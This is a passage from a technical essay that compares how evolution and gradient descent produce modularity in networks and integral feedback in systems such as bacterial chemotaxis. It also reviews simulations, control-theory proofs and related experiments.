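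With two inputs and two outputs, let the first goal be to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). A modular matrix, in which each output copies its own input, satisfies both. Write $(a, b)$ for the weights from the two inputs to the first output. The first goal requires $a+b=1$, which gives a line of equally accurate solutions. The penalty on the weights is smallest at the point on this line closest to zero, $(½, ½)$, so a fixed goal leads to an output that averages both inputs. The penalty is twice as large at the modular solution, $(1, 0)$. The second goal requires $a-b=1$. When the goals alternate, the weights move towards one line and then the other, and end up near the crossing point, $(1, 0)$.

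The model also explains the speed-up. Under the first goal alone, the weights reach the line quickly but move along it slowly, because only the small cost pushes them in that direction. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the time constant is about 0.25 for approaching the line and 50 for moving along it. When the goals alternate rapidly, the direction that is flat for one goal is steep for the other, and the time constant is about 0.5 in every direction.

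If the goals stop changing, the modules slowly disappear. Kashtan and colleagues cite some evidence of this in nature. Bacteria that live in constant surroundings, such as parasites inside cells, seem to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria that live in soil. But this is a correlation, and parasites differ from soil bacteria in many other ways.

The model is directly relevant to trained networks because it simulates evolution as gradient ascent and penalizes the sum of the squared weights, the same penalty as weight decay, which is common in machine learning. So at least in a linear network, changing goals can produce modules without a population or random mutation. Genetic algorithms gave similar results.

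However, switching isn't necessary in the model either. The modular matrix is the only one that satisfies both goals, so it is task-required structure for the pair, and a linear network trained on both goals at once would reach it too. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge the shared solution as a limitation of the model, since the goals in the nonlinear simulations have none. They also describe special cases in which two goals share a non-modular solution, and alternating between them leads rapidly to that solution. In this model, alternation leads to the solution the goals share, so modules appear only when that solution is modular.

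### Connection costs

Modules may evolve even without changing goals. Connections use material and energy, and long ones delay signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested whether selection to reduce these drawbacks can produce modules by itself. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both objects were present, and ran each condition 50 times. Selection depended on accuracy alone in one condition and also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths in the other. The length criterion applied only 25 percent of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

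| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from networks that had already reached perfect accuracy on the first goal. The modular networks adapted about twenty times faster to a change their ancestors had never encountered. So modularity helps when goals change, but in these runs it can't have evolved for that reason.

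The controls are convincing evidence that the connection cost caused the modularity. Modularity did not rise when Clune and colleagues replaced the cost with a random number, and basing the cost on the number of connections worked as well as basing it on their squared length. Modules also did not appear when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so sparse mutants are not enough without selection for sparseness.

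One result suggests that part of the effect does not depend on the task's structure. Clune and colleagues had the networks determine whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised $Q$, though less than on the divisible task. Networks with low connection costs tend to be modular whatever they compute, and the same correlation appeared in random networks.

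Livingston and colleagues evolved the controllers of ten physical swimming robots over ten generations, selecting only for how much light the robots gathered. Average fitness doubled, but neither modularity nor sparseness increased. Within each generation, selection favoured sparse connections to the motors, and modularity correlated with sparseness. This fits the idea that modularity is a by-product of sparseness, but ten generations of ten robots is a small sample, and a software fault made the controllers' outputs swing wildly.

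It is less clear how much of biology connection costs explain. There is strong evidence that evolution has shortened wiring in nervous systems. For networks of genes or proteins, where a "connection" may be just a binding site, Clune and colleagues suggest plausible costs but say these need further study.

### Specialisation and duplication

Gene networks may also become modular because they must produce more than one pattern of gene activity. In 2010 Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner simulated networks that had to produce two patterns, in which some genes had the same activity and others differed. Modules evolved, plausibly because they let the activity of the differing genes change without disturbing the rest. This resembles evolution under changing goals, except that a single network must produce both patterns without further mutation.

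*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes a related model in which the two target patterns alternated instead. Modularity did not evolve under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change. The models differed in other respects, such as whether gene activity was continuous, so the alternation may not be the reason.

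Computational efficiency alone is apparently not enough to make modularity evolve. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, started from a finding that fixed modular designs slightly outperform non-modular ones in networks of 145 nodes. But when the wiring could evolve in small steps, every simulation ended at a non-modular local optimum. Copying an existing piece of the network was a workable way to produce several modules. Genomes duplicate genes, but gradient descent has no such operation, so if duplication is an important source of modules in biology, that part of the evidence doesn't apply to gradient descent.

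### An attempt at replication

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, began looking for selection theorems about modularity, with Wentworth as mentor. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects the team's posts. Early on, the team repeated the 2005 retina experiment. Their networks came out non-modular under both fixed and changing goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection method they tried.

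They described the failure as tentative. They had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing parents, and they had not tried the logic circuits. But they argued that if the effect were as general as the original work suggested, it should survive such small changes.

The team proposed two explanations. Because the same two goals kept recurring, evolution might have found non-modular networks that happened to switch easily between them. To prevent this, the team proposed drawing each new goal from a large family with the same subgoals and never repeating one. The second explanation was that their search may have been unable to reach the modular solutions at all.

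The first explanation accounts for the team's result but not the original one, since Kashtan and Alon also alternated between two goals and did get modules. Clune and colleagues also got modules in their version of the retina task. At the best switching rates, changing goals gave about as much modularity as connection costs did, and combining the two gave more than either alone. Changing goals had a weaker effect when the environment changed slowly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) also notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. Changing goals most likely do produce modularity, but only under some conditions.

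In a later post, the team still listed the result as unreplicated. They asked for volunteers to try the logic circuits, for which Kashtan had offered his original code. They then turned to how to define modularity.

### Alternating losses

Under gradient descent no lineage can win by adapting first, but switching between goals can still affect where training goes. Suppose that training takes one small step on a loss $L_1$ and then one on a loss $L_2$. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting point, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their matrices of second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the weights move. After the first step, the gradient of $L_2$ is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$. The two steps together move the weights by

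$$\Delta w\approx-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1.$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2H_1g_2$. Averaged over the two orders, the movement is

$$\Delta w\approx-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2).$$

By the product rule, the final bracket is the gradient of the inner product $g_1\cdot g_2$. Therefore

$$\Delta w\approx-\eta\,\nabla\!\left[L_1+L_2-\frac{\eta}{2}\,g_1\cdot g_2\right].$$

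Alternating between the two tasks, compared with taking a single step on both losses together, adds a small bias toward weights where the two gradients agree, so that improving one task also improves the other.

The bonus for agreement is a difference between two ways of taking finite steps. Compared with a path of infinitely small steps on $L_1+L_2$, the same calculation gives a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{4}(\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2)$, with no inner product.

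Agreement also differs from modularity. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is zero if the network handles the tasks with entirely separate weights, negative if the tasks pull shared weights in opposite directions, and positive if they pull them the same way. The bonus therefore favours separation over conflict, but cooperative sharing over both. It also vanishes wherever the weights solve both tasks perfectly, because both gradients are then zero, so it can't favour a modular solution over a tangled one at that stage.

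In the exactly solvable model, the bonus has no effect, and the modules come from the sum of the losses. Apart from the small cost term, the two gradients lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so their inner product is zero everywhere.

The approximation holds only if each step barely changes the other task's gradient, so the learning rate $\eta$ times the largest curvature must be well below 1. With $k$ steps on each goal before a switch, $k\eta$ replaces $\eta$. The bonus grows with $k$ at first, but the approximation fails once the network gets substantially closer to solving each goal before the switch. It also fails for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of one task's gradient into the next task's steps. If the order of the tasks is fixed, there remains another term that is not the gradient of any loss.

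The retina goals need long intervals between switches because "both objects" and "at least one object" give opposite answers whenever exactly one object is present. A network that receives no cue about the current goal can't satisfy both. If the right answers are +1 and −1, rapid alternation with a squared-error loss pulls the output for these patterns towards 0, so the network never learns a solution to one goal that it could rewire for the other. A fair test using gradient descent must let the network learn each goal before the switch, as evolution could in 20 generations.

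"Nearby" means something different for evolution and for gradient descent. Gradient descent that alternates between two sets of solutions should also tend to end up where the sets are close together, since it usually stops soon after reaching each one. But it can change every weight slightly at once, so a small change can be spread across the whole network. In the retina simulations of Clune and colleagues, whose mutations worked much like those of Kashtan and Alon, an offspring had about two altered weights on average. Evolution can then reach a solution that differs in two weights much more easily than one that differs slightly in fifty, which favours networks that can meet a new goal by changing only a few connections. If this argument is right, part of the link between changing goals and modules depends on mutations that affect few weights, and that part would not carry over to gradient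 descent.

### Modules in networks trained by gradient descent

One small experiment suggests that changing goals has at least a weak effect on modularity. Following a proposal by the AI Safety Camp team, a volunteer trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$. Some networks always had to predict $x+y$. The others had to predict $ax+by$, with $a$ and $b$ changing during training, and returned to the plain sum for the last 10 of 100 rounds. The volunteer then swapped one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its overall size. This change should be smaller in a network with a separate part for each digit, because much of the activity should stay the same. It was 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the changing one, over about four runs of each.

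The volunteer was not satisfied with the measure. The switching also may not have been the cause, because a network that must produce many different weighted sums has to keep the values of both digits, whereas one that always adds them does not. The experiment lacked a control network with a separate output for each weighted sum, trained on all of them at once. If that network scored as low as the switched one, the mixture of tasks would be responsible rather than the switching.

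The evidence on connection penalties is stronger. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation as the penalty on connections rose, but that performance collapsed when the penalty was too high. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers on five arithmetic rules at once, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a^2$, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. They then estimated how much each weight mattered to each rule and calculated a score that is higher when the important weights each serve mainly one rule. For the weights leading into the third hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 with no penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with a stronger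 one. The weights into the first layer stayed mostly shared between rules.

Unlike $Q$, which measures how the weights are grouped, this score measures what they do. Shi and colleagues also checked the score by silencing all the weights except those selected for one rule. The reduced network still performed that rule well but did worse on the other rules.

A penalty on the squared weights had a much weaker effect. The line $a+b=1$ from the solvable model shows why the form of the penalty matters:

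| Penalty | Spread weights (½, ½) | One connection (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Number of connections | 2 | 1 |

A squared penalty favours many weak connections over a few strong ones, while a penalty on the number of connections does the opposite. The sum of absolute values is neutral in this example, but it favours a single connection as soon as one input is slightly stronger than the other. The penalty in Clune and colleagues' experiments was effectively a count, because it depended on each connection's length and not on its weight. Weight decay uses squares, so it is a poor substitute for the cost of wiring in a brain.

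Noise can have a similar effect to a connection cost. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. Although the task divides perfectly, gradient descent found tangled solutions, in which early layers mix the inputs and later ones unmix them. Noise of constant size did not help. Qian and colleagues showed that it acts like a squared penalty on the weights, which charges nothing extra for mixing. But when the noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, roughly as it does in real neurons, the networks formed four separate channels. For noise whose variance is proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, the expected increase in error in a network with one hidden layer is

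$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha},$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is its weight to output $i$. Units that are both very active and strongly connected become expensive. The effect needs nonlinear units and a large amount of training data, and too much noise harms accuracy.

Some trained networks may be more modular than these measures indicate. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, most single units contributed to both of two unrelated tasks, so the network appeared to have no modules. But some combinations of units mattered mainly to one task or the other. $Q$ can't detect such modules because it treats each unit as a node. The choice of measure can also make a network look modular when it may not be. Daniel Filian, co-author of a study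 that had reported modularity in trained image networks, said that with a different measure, the same experiments showed no more modularity than chance would produce. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in the wider literature. One earlier study located subnetworks for particular tasks but found that networks mostly did not reuse them for other tasks, while later work on language and vision models found more division into parts.

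Connection costs are therefore the cause of modularity that transfers best from evolution to gradient descent. They change what counts as a good network, so they can affect any process that improves networks in small steps, and they have produced modules or specialised parts under both mutation and gradient descent. However, a modular brain is evidence about a trained network only if the training includes a comparable connection cost, which ordinary weight decay does not provide. Changing goals transfer less well. Training on many tasks can reproduce their effect when the tasks share a modular solution but no non-modular one, as in the linear model. But modular networks' advantage of adapting quickly after a goal switch depends on rival lineages and on mutations that alter only a few connections, and standard training on shuffled data has neither.

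## Integral feedback in bacterial chemotaxis

Control theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, any system that completely cancels a constant disturbance must contain integral feedback, whatever process built the system. Proofs that a task requires modules exist only for a few simple models. The best-studied biological example of integral feedback is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards food and away from harmful chemicals.

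### How E. coli resets its tumbling rate

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so runs toward more attractant last longer. If the concentration then stays there, the tumbling rate returns to its old value within minutes. Biologists call this adaptation, in the same sense that eyes adapt to bright light. It keeps the cell sensitive to further changes across about five orders of magnitude of concentration.

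The signal starts at receptors in the cell membrane, which form complexes with an enzyme called CheA. Active complexes attach phosphate to a messenger protein, which acts on the motors to make the cell tumble. Attractant almost immediately makes the complexes less likely to be active. Two slower enzymes modify the receptors: CheR attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags), and CheB removes them. Each methyl group makes a complex more likely to be active.

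The effects of attractant and methylation can cancel. With the parameters from Mello and Tu's *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, a receptor with two methyl groups is active half the time when empty and an eighth of the time when it holds attractant. A third methyl group makes the occupied receptor active half the time again. But the cell has to add the right amount of methylation for every attractant concentration, and early models assumed that the reaction rates had exactly the values needed.

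Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a mechanism that needs no such tuning. In its simplest form, CheR always works at full speed and CheB acts only on active complexes. If $m$ is the amount of methylation and $A$ the number of active complexes, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=V_R-V_B\,\frac{A}{K+A},$$

where $V_R$ and $V_B$ are the top speeds of the two enzymes and $K$ is a constant. The attractant concentration does not appear. Methylation therefore stops changing at only one level of activity,

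$$A^*=\frac{K\,V_R}{V_B-V_R},$$

provided that $V_B$ is larger than $V_R$. Below this level methylation builds up and raises the activity, and above it the reverse happens.

Suppose $V_B$ is three times $V_R$, so $A^*=K/2$. A cell with twice as much CheR settles at $2K$, four times the activity, and tumbles far more, but it still returns exactly to its own normal level after each stimulus. The model thus predicts that the precision of adaptation is robust but the normal tumbling rate is not.

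Barkai and Leibler checked this in a fuller model by simulating 6,157 versions with randomly altered parameters. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80 percent of the versions stayed within 15 percent of perfect adaptation. Most of the rate constants could change individually by several orders of magnitude without greatly impairing adaptation. Adaptation time, about ten minutes in the original version, varied widely.

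Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then tested the prediction in living bacteria. They took mutants that lacked one of the chemotaxis proteins and put the protein back in controlled amounts. The normal tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed strongly with the amount of protein, but the precision of adaptation did not. Even with 12 times the usual CheB, the ratio of the tumbling rates before and after the stimulus was 1.09, where 1 is perfect adaptation. A mechanism that depended on finely tuned amounts of protein would have lost precision. The experiment also confirmed the prediction that the tumbling rate and adaptation time would vary, which makes it better evidence for the mechanism than robustness alone.

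Similar variation occurs naturally, because bacteria contain so few copies of CheR that the number differs by chance between genetically identical cells. In the model, varying this number between 100 and 300 makes the adaptation time and the normal tumbling rate vary together, as biologists had already observed.

### Integral and proportional control

A simpler model shows why the mechanism works. Let $y$ be the activity, $y^*$ its normal level, $d$ the drop that the attractant causes and $m$ the rise that methylation causes, so that $y=y^*+m-d$. In integral feedback, the correction changes at a rate proportional to the error:

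$$\frac{dm}{dt}=k\,(y^*-y).$$

At any steady state the left side is zero, so $y=y^*$. This holds for every value of $k$ and $d$, and it would still hold if $y$ depended on $m$ and $d$ in a more complicated way, as long as the system settles. After a sudden disturbance the error shrinks as $d\,e^{-kt}$, so $k$ affects how fast the cell adapts but not its final activity. In Barkai and Leibler's equation the right side is a curve instead of a straight line, but it is also zero at only one activity.

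Proportional control makes the correction itself proportional to the current error, $m=g\,(y^*-y)$. The remaining error is then

$$y^*-y=\frac{d}{1+g}.$$

A proportional controller with a gain $g$ of 9 leaves a tenth of the disturbance, and one with a gain of 99 leaves a hundredth. The error cannot reach zero, because the correction would then be zero too. An integral controller can maintain its correction when the error is zero because $m$ has accumulated from past errors.

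Between the two lies a leaky integrator, whose stored correction decays at a rate $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=k\,(y^*-y)-\lambda m.$$

Under a constant disturbance $d$, a leaky integrator with gain $k$ and leak rate $\lambda$ has a final error of $d/(1+k/\lambda)$, the same as a proportional controller with gain $k/\lambda$. The error is therefore small when the leak is slow, but it is zero only when there is no leak.

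If the cell swims up a gradient and $d$ rises at a steady rate $s$, integral feedback leaves a constant error of $s/k$, so the cell tumbles less for as long as conditions keep improving. A second integrator would remove this useful error, and the cell would then tumble at its normal rate even while swimming steadily towards food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of reliably sensing changes over time. Selection may have favoured the integrator because it measures how fast the concentration is changing, with the exact return to normal as a by-product.

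### The proof that an integral is necessary

Integral feedback is therefore enough for robust adaptation. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, argued the converse, that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs some form of integral control. They showed that the Barkai–Leibler model has integral control built into its structure.

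The converse rests on the internal model principle, a family of theorems from control theory. A controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a system that can generate the same kind of signal. To cancel a constant disturbance of unknown size, it needs a component that can hold any constant value, as an integrator does when its input is zero. To cancel a disturbance that oscillates at a fixed frequency, it needs an oscillator at that frequency.

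For linear systems the proof takes only a few lines, as Xiao and Doyle show in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*. Let $x$ be the list of the system's internal variables, $w$ a constant disturbance and $e$ the error in the output, with

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Ax+bw,\qquad e=cx+qw.$$

If the system is stable, it settles at $x=-A^{-1}bw$, where the error is $(q-cA^{-1}b)\,w$. This is zero for every $w$ only if $q=cA^{-1}b$. Now define $z=cA^{-1}x$. Its rate of change is

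$$\frac{dz}{dt}=cx+cA^{-1}b\,w=cx+qw=e,$$

so $z$ is the accumulated error. In the simple model of the bacterium, $z$ is $-m/k$, which is the methylation level apart from a constant factor.

The proof does not depend on how the system arose. It assumes that the system is linear and stable, that the disturbance is constant, and that the error vanishes exactly for disturbances of every size. Nonlinear versions need further technical conditions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind one abstract version and found one hard to motivate.

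The word "model" also suggests more than the theorem proves, since the internal model for a constant disturbance is a single stored number. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues requires much more, because the agent must have information about what each action leads to in each state.

A system can have a $z$ without being robust, because the equality $q=cA^{-1}b$ could hold only for particular parameter values and fail when one of them changed. In a robust system, the structure of the network guarantees the equality. In *E. coli*, it is guaranteed because attractant affects the rates of methylation and demethylation only through receptor activity.

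### Adaptation without a visible feedback loop

Some circuits adapt with no feedback from the output. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, found them by searching all 16,038 ways to connect three enzymes so that a signal can pass from an input to an output. They tried 10,000 sets of parameters for each. To count as adapting, the output had to change by more than 20 percent after a 20 percent rise in the input, then return to within 2 percent of its old value.

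No two-enzyme circuit passed the test for adaptation. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that only 395 of the three-enzyme circuits, about 2.5 percent, adapted robustly. All contained at least one of two basic designs. The first is negative feedback through a third enzyme, the buffer. When the enzymes acting on the buffer are saturated, its activity accumulates the output's error, just as methylation does. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* used a different search method and found 31 adapting circuits, all built on the same two designs.

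The second design is the incoherent feedforward loop, in which the input affects the output along two paths of opposite sign. In an example from Xiao and Doyle, an input $w$ causes the cell to produce both an output protein $x_1$ and a second protein $x_2$ that destroys the first. With all the rate constants set to 1,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=w-x_1x_2,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=w-x_2.$$

When $w$ rises, $x_1$ rises at once. Then $x_2$ catches up and brings $x_1$ back down. At steady state, $x_2=w$ and $x_1=1$ for any input $w$.

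The circuit has a hidden integral even though no signal runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The difference $z=x_1-x_2$ changes at the rate $x_2(1-x_1)$, so it accumulates the error, weighted by $x_2$. The theorem thus requires an integral variable, which may exist only as a combination of several components. It does not require a particular component that integrates or a visible loop from output to input.

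Suppose another process also removes the output protein, at the rate $x_1$. The steady state becomes $w/(w+1)$, which is 0.5 for an input of 1 and 0.75 for an input of 3, so adaptation fails. A feedback integrator driven by the output's error would correct for the extra loss without being redesigned. A feedforward loop works only if its second path matches the first, so designing one requires knowledge of the system it acts on, as Xiao and Doyle note.

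Later theorems extend these results beyond three components. In 2018 Robyn Araujo and Lance Liotta proved that robustly adapting networks of any size break down into generalised versions of the two designs. Ankit Gupta and Mustafa Khammash (2022) derived an internal model principle for chemical networks whose output returns to its set level after changes in almost any parameter, a stricter requirement. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, found that all reaction networks capable of adaptation use a form of integral control, sometimes with several integrals working together. These proofs are better evidence that the structure is necessary than its independent evolution in many species would be, since separate lineages can share a bias.

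But chemistry restricts the form of the integral. Xiao and Doyle point out that the concentration of a substance cannot obey $dz/dt=\mu-x_1$ directly, because the second term would go on removing the substance after none was left. Cells therefore have to build an integral out of several reactions, for example with saturated enzymes. An electrical circuit can use a capacitor, and an artificial neural network can use a unit that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Someone who looked for the methylation circuit in a trained network could therefore miss an integrator built in a different way.

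### Near-perfect adaptation

The theorem concerns errors of exactly zero, which real cells may never achieve. Mello and Tu analysed a more complete model of chemotaxis and found six conditions for perfect adaptation. One of them holds exactly only if certain protein concentrations and rate constants happen to balance, so in this model perfect adaptation does need some tuning. They then broke the conditions one at a time and measured how far the messenger protein ended up from its original level:

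| Change to the model | Error |
|---|---|
| One of the two enzymes binds active and inactive receptors equally | 10–15% |
| Attractant reduces the activity of fully methylated receptors by an eighth | 6% |
| Attractant reduces it by half | 25% |
| Removal of methyl groups speeds up twofold, relative to addition, at one of four steps | up to about 25% |
| The rate of phosphate transfer no longer depends on receptor activity | under 1% |

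When neither enzyme distinguished active from inactive receptors, the model adapted poorly. In other cases, its errors often stayed small for reasons unrelated to the integral, for example because few receptors are ever without methyl groups. Mello and Tu concluded that the robustness of real bacteria depends on this large region of near-perfect adaptation around the perfect case. The response to another amino acid, serine, does not adapt perfectly even in normal cells. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues remark in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* that biologists generally regarded adaptation as precise but had made little effort to measure its precision.

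Natural selection puts little pressure on cells to eliminate the last small error in adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may serve a cell well enough. A proportional controller with a gain of 99 can also bring the error within 1 percent without an integral. But a fast proportional controller suppresses the initial response along with the final error, and a bacterium needs that response to steer. Ma and colleagues searched for circuits with both a strong response and an error within 2 percent, and every robust circuit they found contained at least one of the two designs. For small enzyme circuits, then, something close to an integral seems necessary even for approximate adaptation, though this finding comes from a search and the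 linear proof does not cover it.

### What simulated evolution and gradient descent found

In 2008 Paul François and Eric Siggia evolved simulated biochemical networks for adaptation, starting from random networks. They found that a path of steadily improving fitness always led to perfect adaptation, so a process that moves in small steps can reach it. *φ-evo*, a program for such simulations, reproduces this work. According to its description, evolution typically arrives at several networks with different wiring.

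In *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied gradient descent to the same task. They simulated two genes and used a small neural network to calculate how fast each gene's product formed, given the input and the current amounts of both products. They trained the network to make the first gene's activity follow a target curve that rose quickly after the input changed and then returned to its old level. Training converged quickly and left almost no error after adaptation.

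The trained system contained both a feedback loop and an incoherent feedforward loop, although either one is enough. Shen and colleagues then removed the least important link, retrained the system, and repeated this until only a feedforward loop remained. When they blocked the input's direct effect on the second gene from the start, the same procedure ended with a feedback loop. The task therefore requires the integral, but training favoured the redundant combination because nothing in the loss rewarded a simpler circuit. Penalising large weights hardly simplified the circuit, because a single link in it does not correspond to any one weight of the neural network.

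Their most useful result for the question of transfer came from training in which the input always rose to the same height. Some systems learned to produce a pulse of the right shape without any circuit suited to adaptation. The input slowly raised the second gene's activity, and the second gene activated the first at low levels but inhibited it at high levels. Training on inputs of different heights removed these solutions. The theorem assumes that the error vanishes for disturbances of every size, and training on only one size does not require a system to meet that assumption.

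Gradient descent also favoured some working circuits over others. Shen and colleagues trained 200 systems on a harder task, in which one input had to start an oscillation and another had to produce a steady response, and obtained 64 different circuits. An exhaustive search of a more conventional gene model found 104 that worked. The trained circuits that matched these came mostly from one of two branches, but changing the training settings pushed the search towards the other. Shen and colleagues suspect that the usual practice of starting with weights near zero contributes to the bias.

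In *Adapting machine-learning algorithms to design gene circuits*, Hiscock also trained simulated gene circuits by gradient descent, but for tasks other than adaptation. For three tasks with known solutions (producing a stripe, detecting long pulses, and oscillating), the trained circuits broadly resembled the known ones. For a fourth task, counting pulses, the trained circuit first converted each pulse into an internal pulse of standard size and then integrated those. Integrating the input directly, the obvious solution, would have made the total depend on each pulse's strength and duration. Integration appeared because counting requires a running total, but no feedback from the count was necessary.

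These experiments used gradient descent to set the parameters of biochemical models, so they show that gradient descent can find the circuits, but not that an ordinary neural network trained as a controller will contain an integrator.

### Integrators in recurrent networks

Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which add together terms proportional to the error, its integral and its rate of change. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, restate the classical fact that such a controller is exactly a small recurrent network, one that carries information from one time step to the next. The network stores two numbers, the running integral and the last error, and its three output weights correspond to the strengths of the three terms.

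They also prove that an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a very common kind of recurrent network, cannot do the same. Each of its hidden units has a value between −1 and 1, so its output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, plus a constant. If the error stays at 1, an integral controller's output grows without limit, so no LSTM of any width can match it at all times. For example, 64 hidden units with output weights of 0.1 can produce at most 6.4 if the constant is zero, and an integral term that grows by 0.1 per step passes that value after 64 steps. An LSTM can still learn the integral over the length of time on which it is trained.

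This limit matters less for regulation than it may seem, because in a working control loop the error dies away and the correction only has to grow as large as the disturbance. The bacterium's memory is also bounded, since each receptor in Mello and Tu's model can hold at most four methyl groups, but a bounded memory can in principle cancel any disturbance within its range.

The leak is a more serious problem. At each step an LSTM multiplies its stored value by a "forget gate", a number that is always below 1. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues note that an exact integral would require changes to the standard design. In the simple control loop above, a memory that keeps a fraction $f$ of its value per step and adds $k$ times the error behaves in the long run like a proportional controller with gain $k/(1-f)$. With $k=0.1$, about 9 percent of the disturbance remains when $f=0.99$, and about 1 percent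 when $f=0.999$. At 1 percent, the squared error is only a ten-thousandth of its original value, so gradient descent puts little pressure on the network to remove it. Selection is similarly weak when the remaining gain in fitness is too small to outweigh genetic drift.

A designer can avoid the leak by building in an exact integral. When Félix-Arredondo and colleagues did this and trained only the three output weights on the loss from a single time step, gradient descent reached the same optimal values from every starting point. For longer periods, they added a trainable recurrent part to a PID controller and compared it with a heavily tuned PID controller on three families of simulated systems. Training that started from the tuned controller reduced the loss by 1.9 to 3.5 percent. Training that started from generic settings missed the planned target of a 5 percent improvement in all three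 families, and did worse than the tuned controller on the two nonlinear ones. So training did not reliably make up for a poor starting point, even with an exact integral in place.

Integral action is therefore task-required structure only when the disturbances persist and vary in size, the error must vanish over times longer than the memory's leak time, and the architecture can hold a value. If training episodes are short, or if a tenth of the disturbance may remain, a trained network can do well without an integrator. The theorem does not apply to an image classifier that processes each picture once, because the classifier has no steady state to return to.

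Robustness to internal changes carries over least from bacteria to trained networks. The number of CheR molecules varies between *E. coli* cells, so a finely tuned circuit would fail in many of them. A trained network's weights stay fixed after training, and ordinary gradient descent never tests the network with altered weights. The network could therefore rely on a balance between weights too precise for any bacterium to maintain. Varying the system that the network controls might supply the missing pressure for robustness, because a correction tuned to one system would fail on another.

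Researchers could test a trained controller by holding a disturbance for ten times as long as any in training. If the controller relies on a leaky memory or a learned trick, the error should return or never fully disappear. If the error stays at zero, they could look for a combination of hidden units that changes at each step in proportion to the error, and shift its value to see whether the output moves and then recovers. They could also rescale the other weights by a factor of two, as Barkai and Leibler did with reaction rates, to see whether the network's wiring guarantees the integral or the integral depends on exact weights.

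## What the genome stores and what learning adds: the genomic bottleneck and the Baldwin effect

*E. coli* steers with a handful of proteins, and its DNA contains a gene for each. The human genome is too small to specify a brain part by part in this way. It has about 3 billion nucleotides (the letters of DNA), each of one of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so identifying the target of every synapse takes about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

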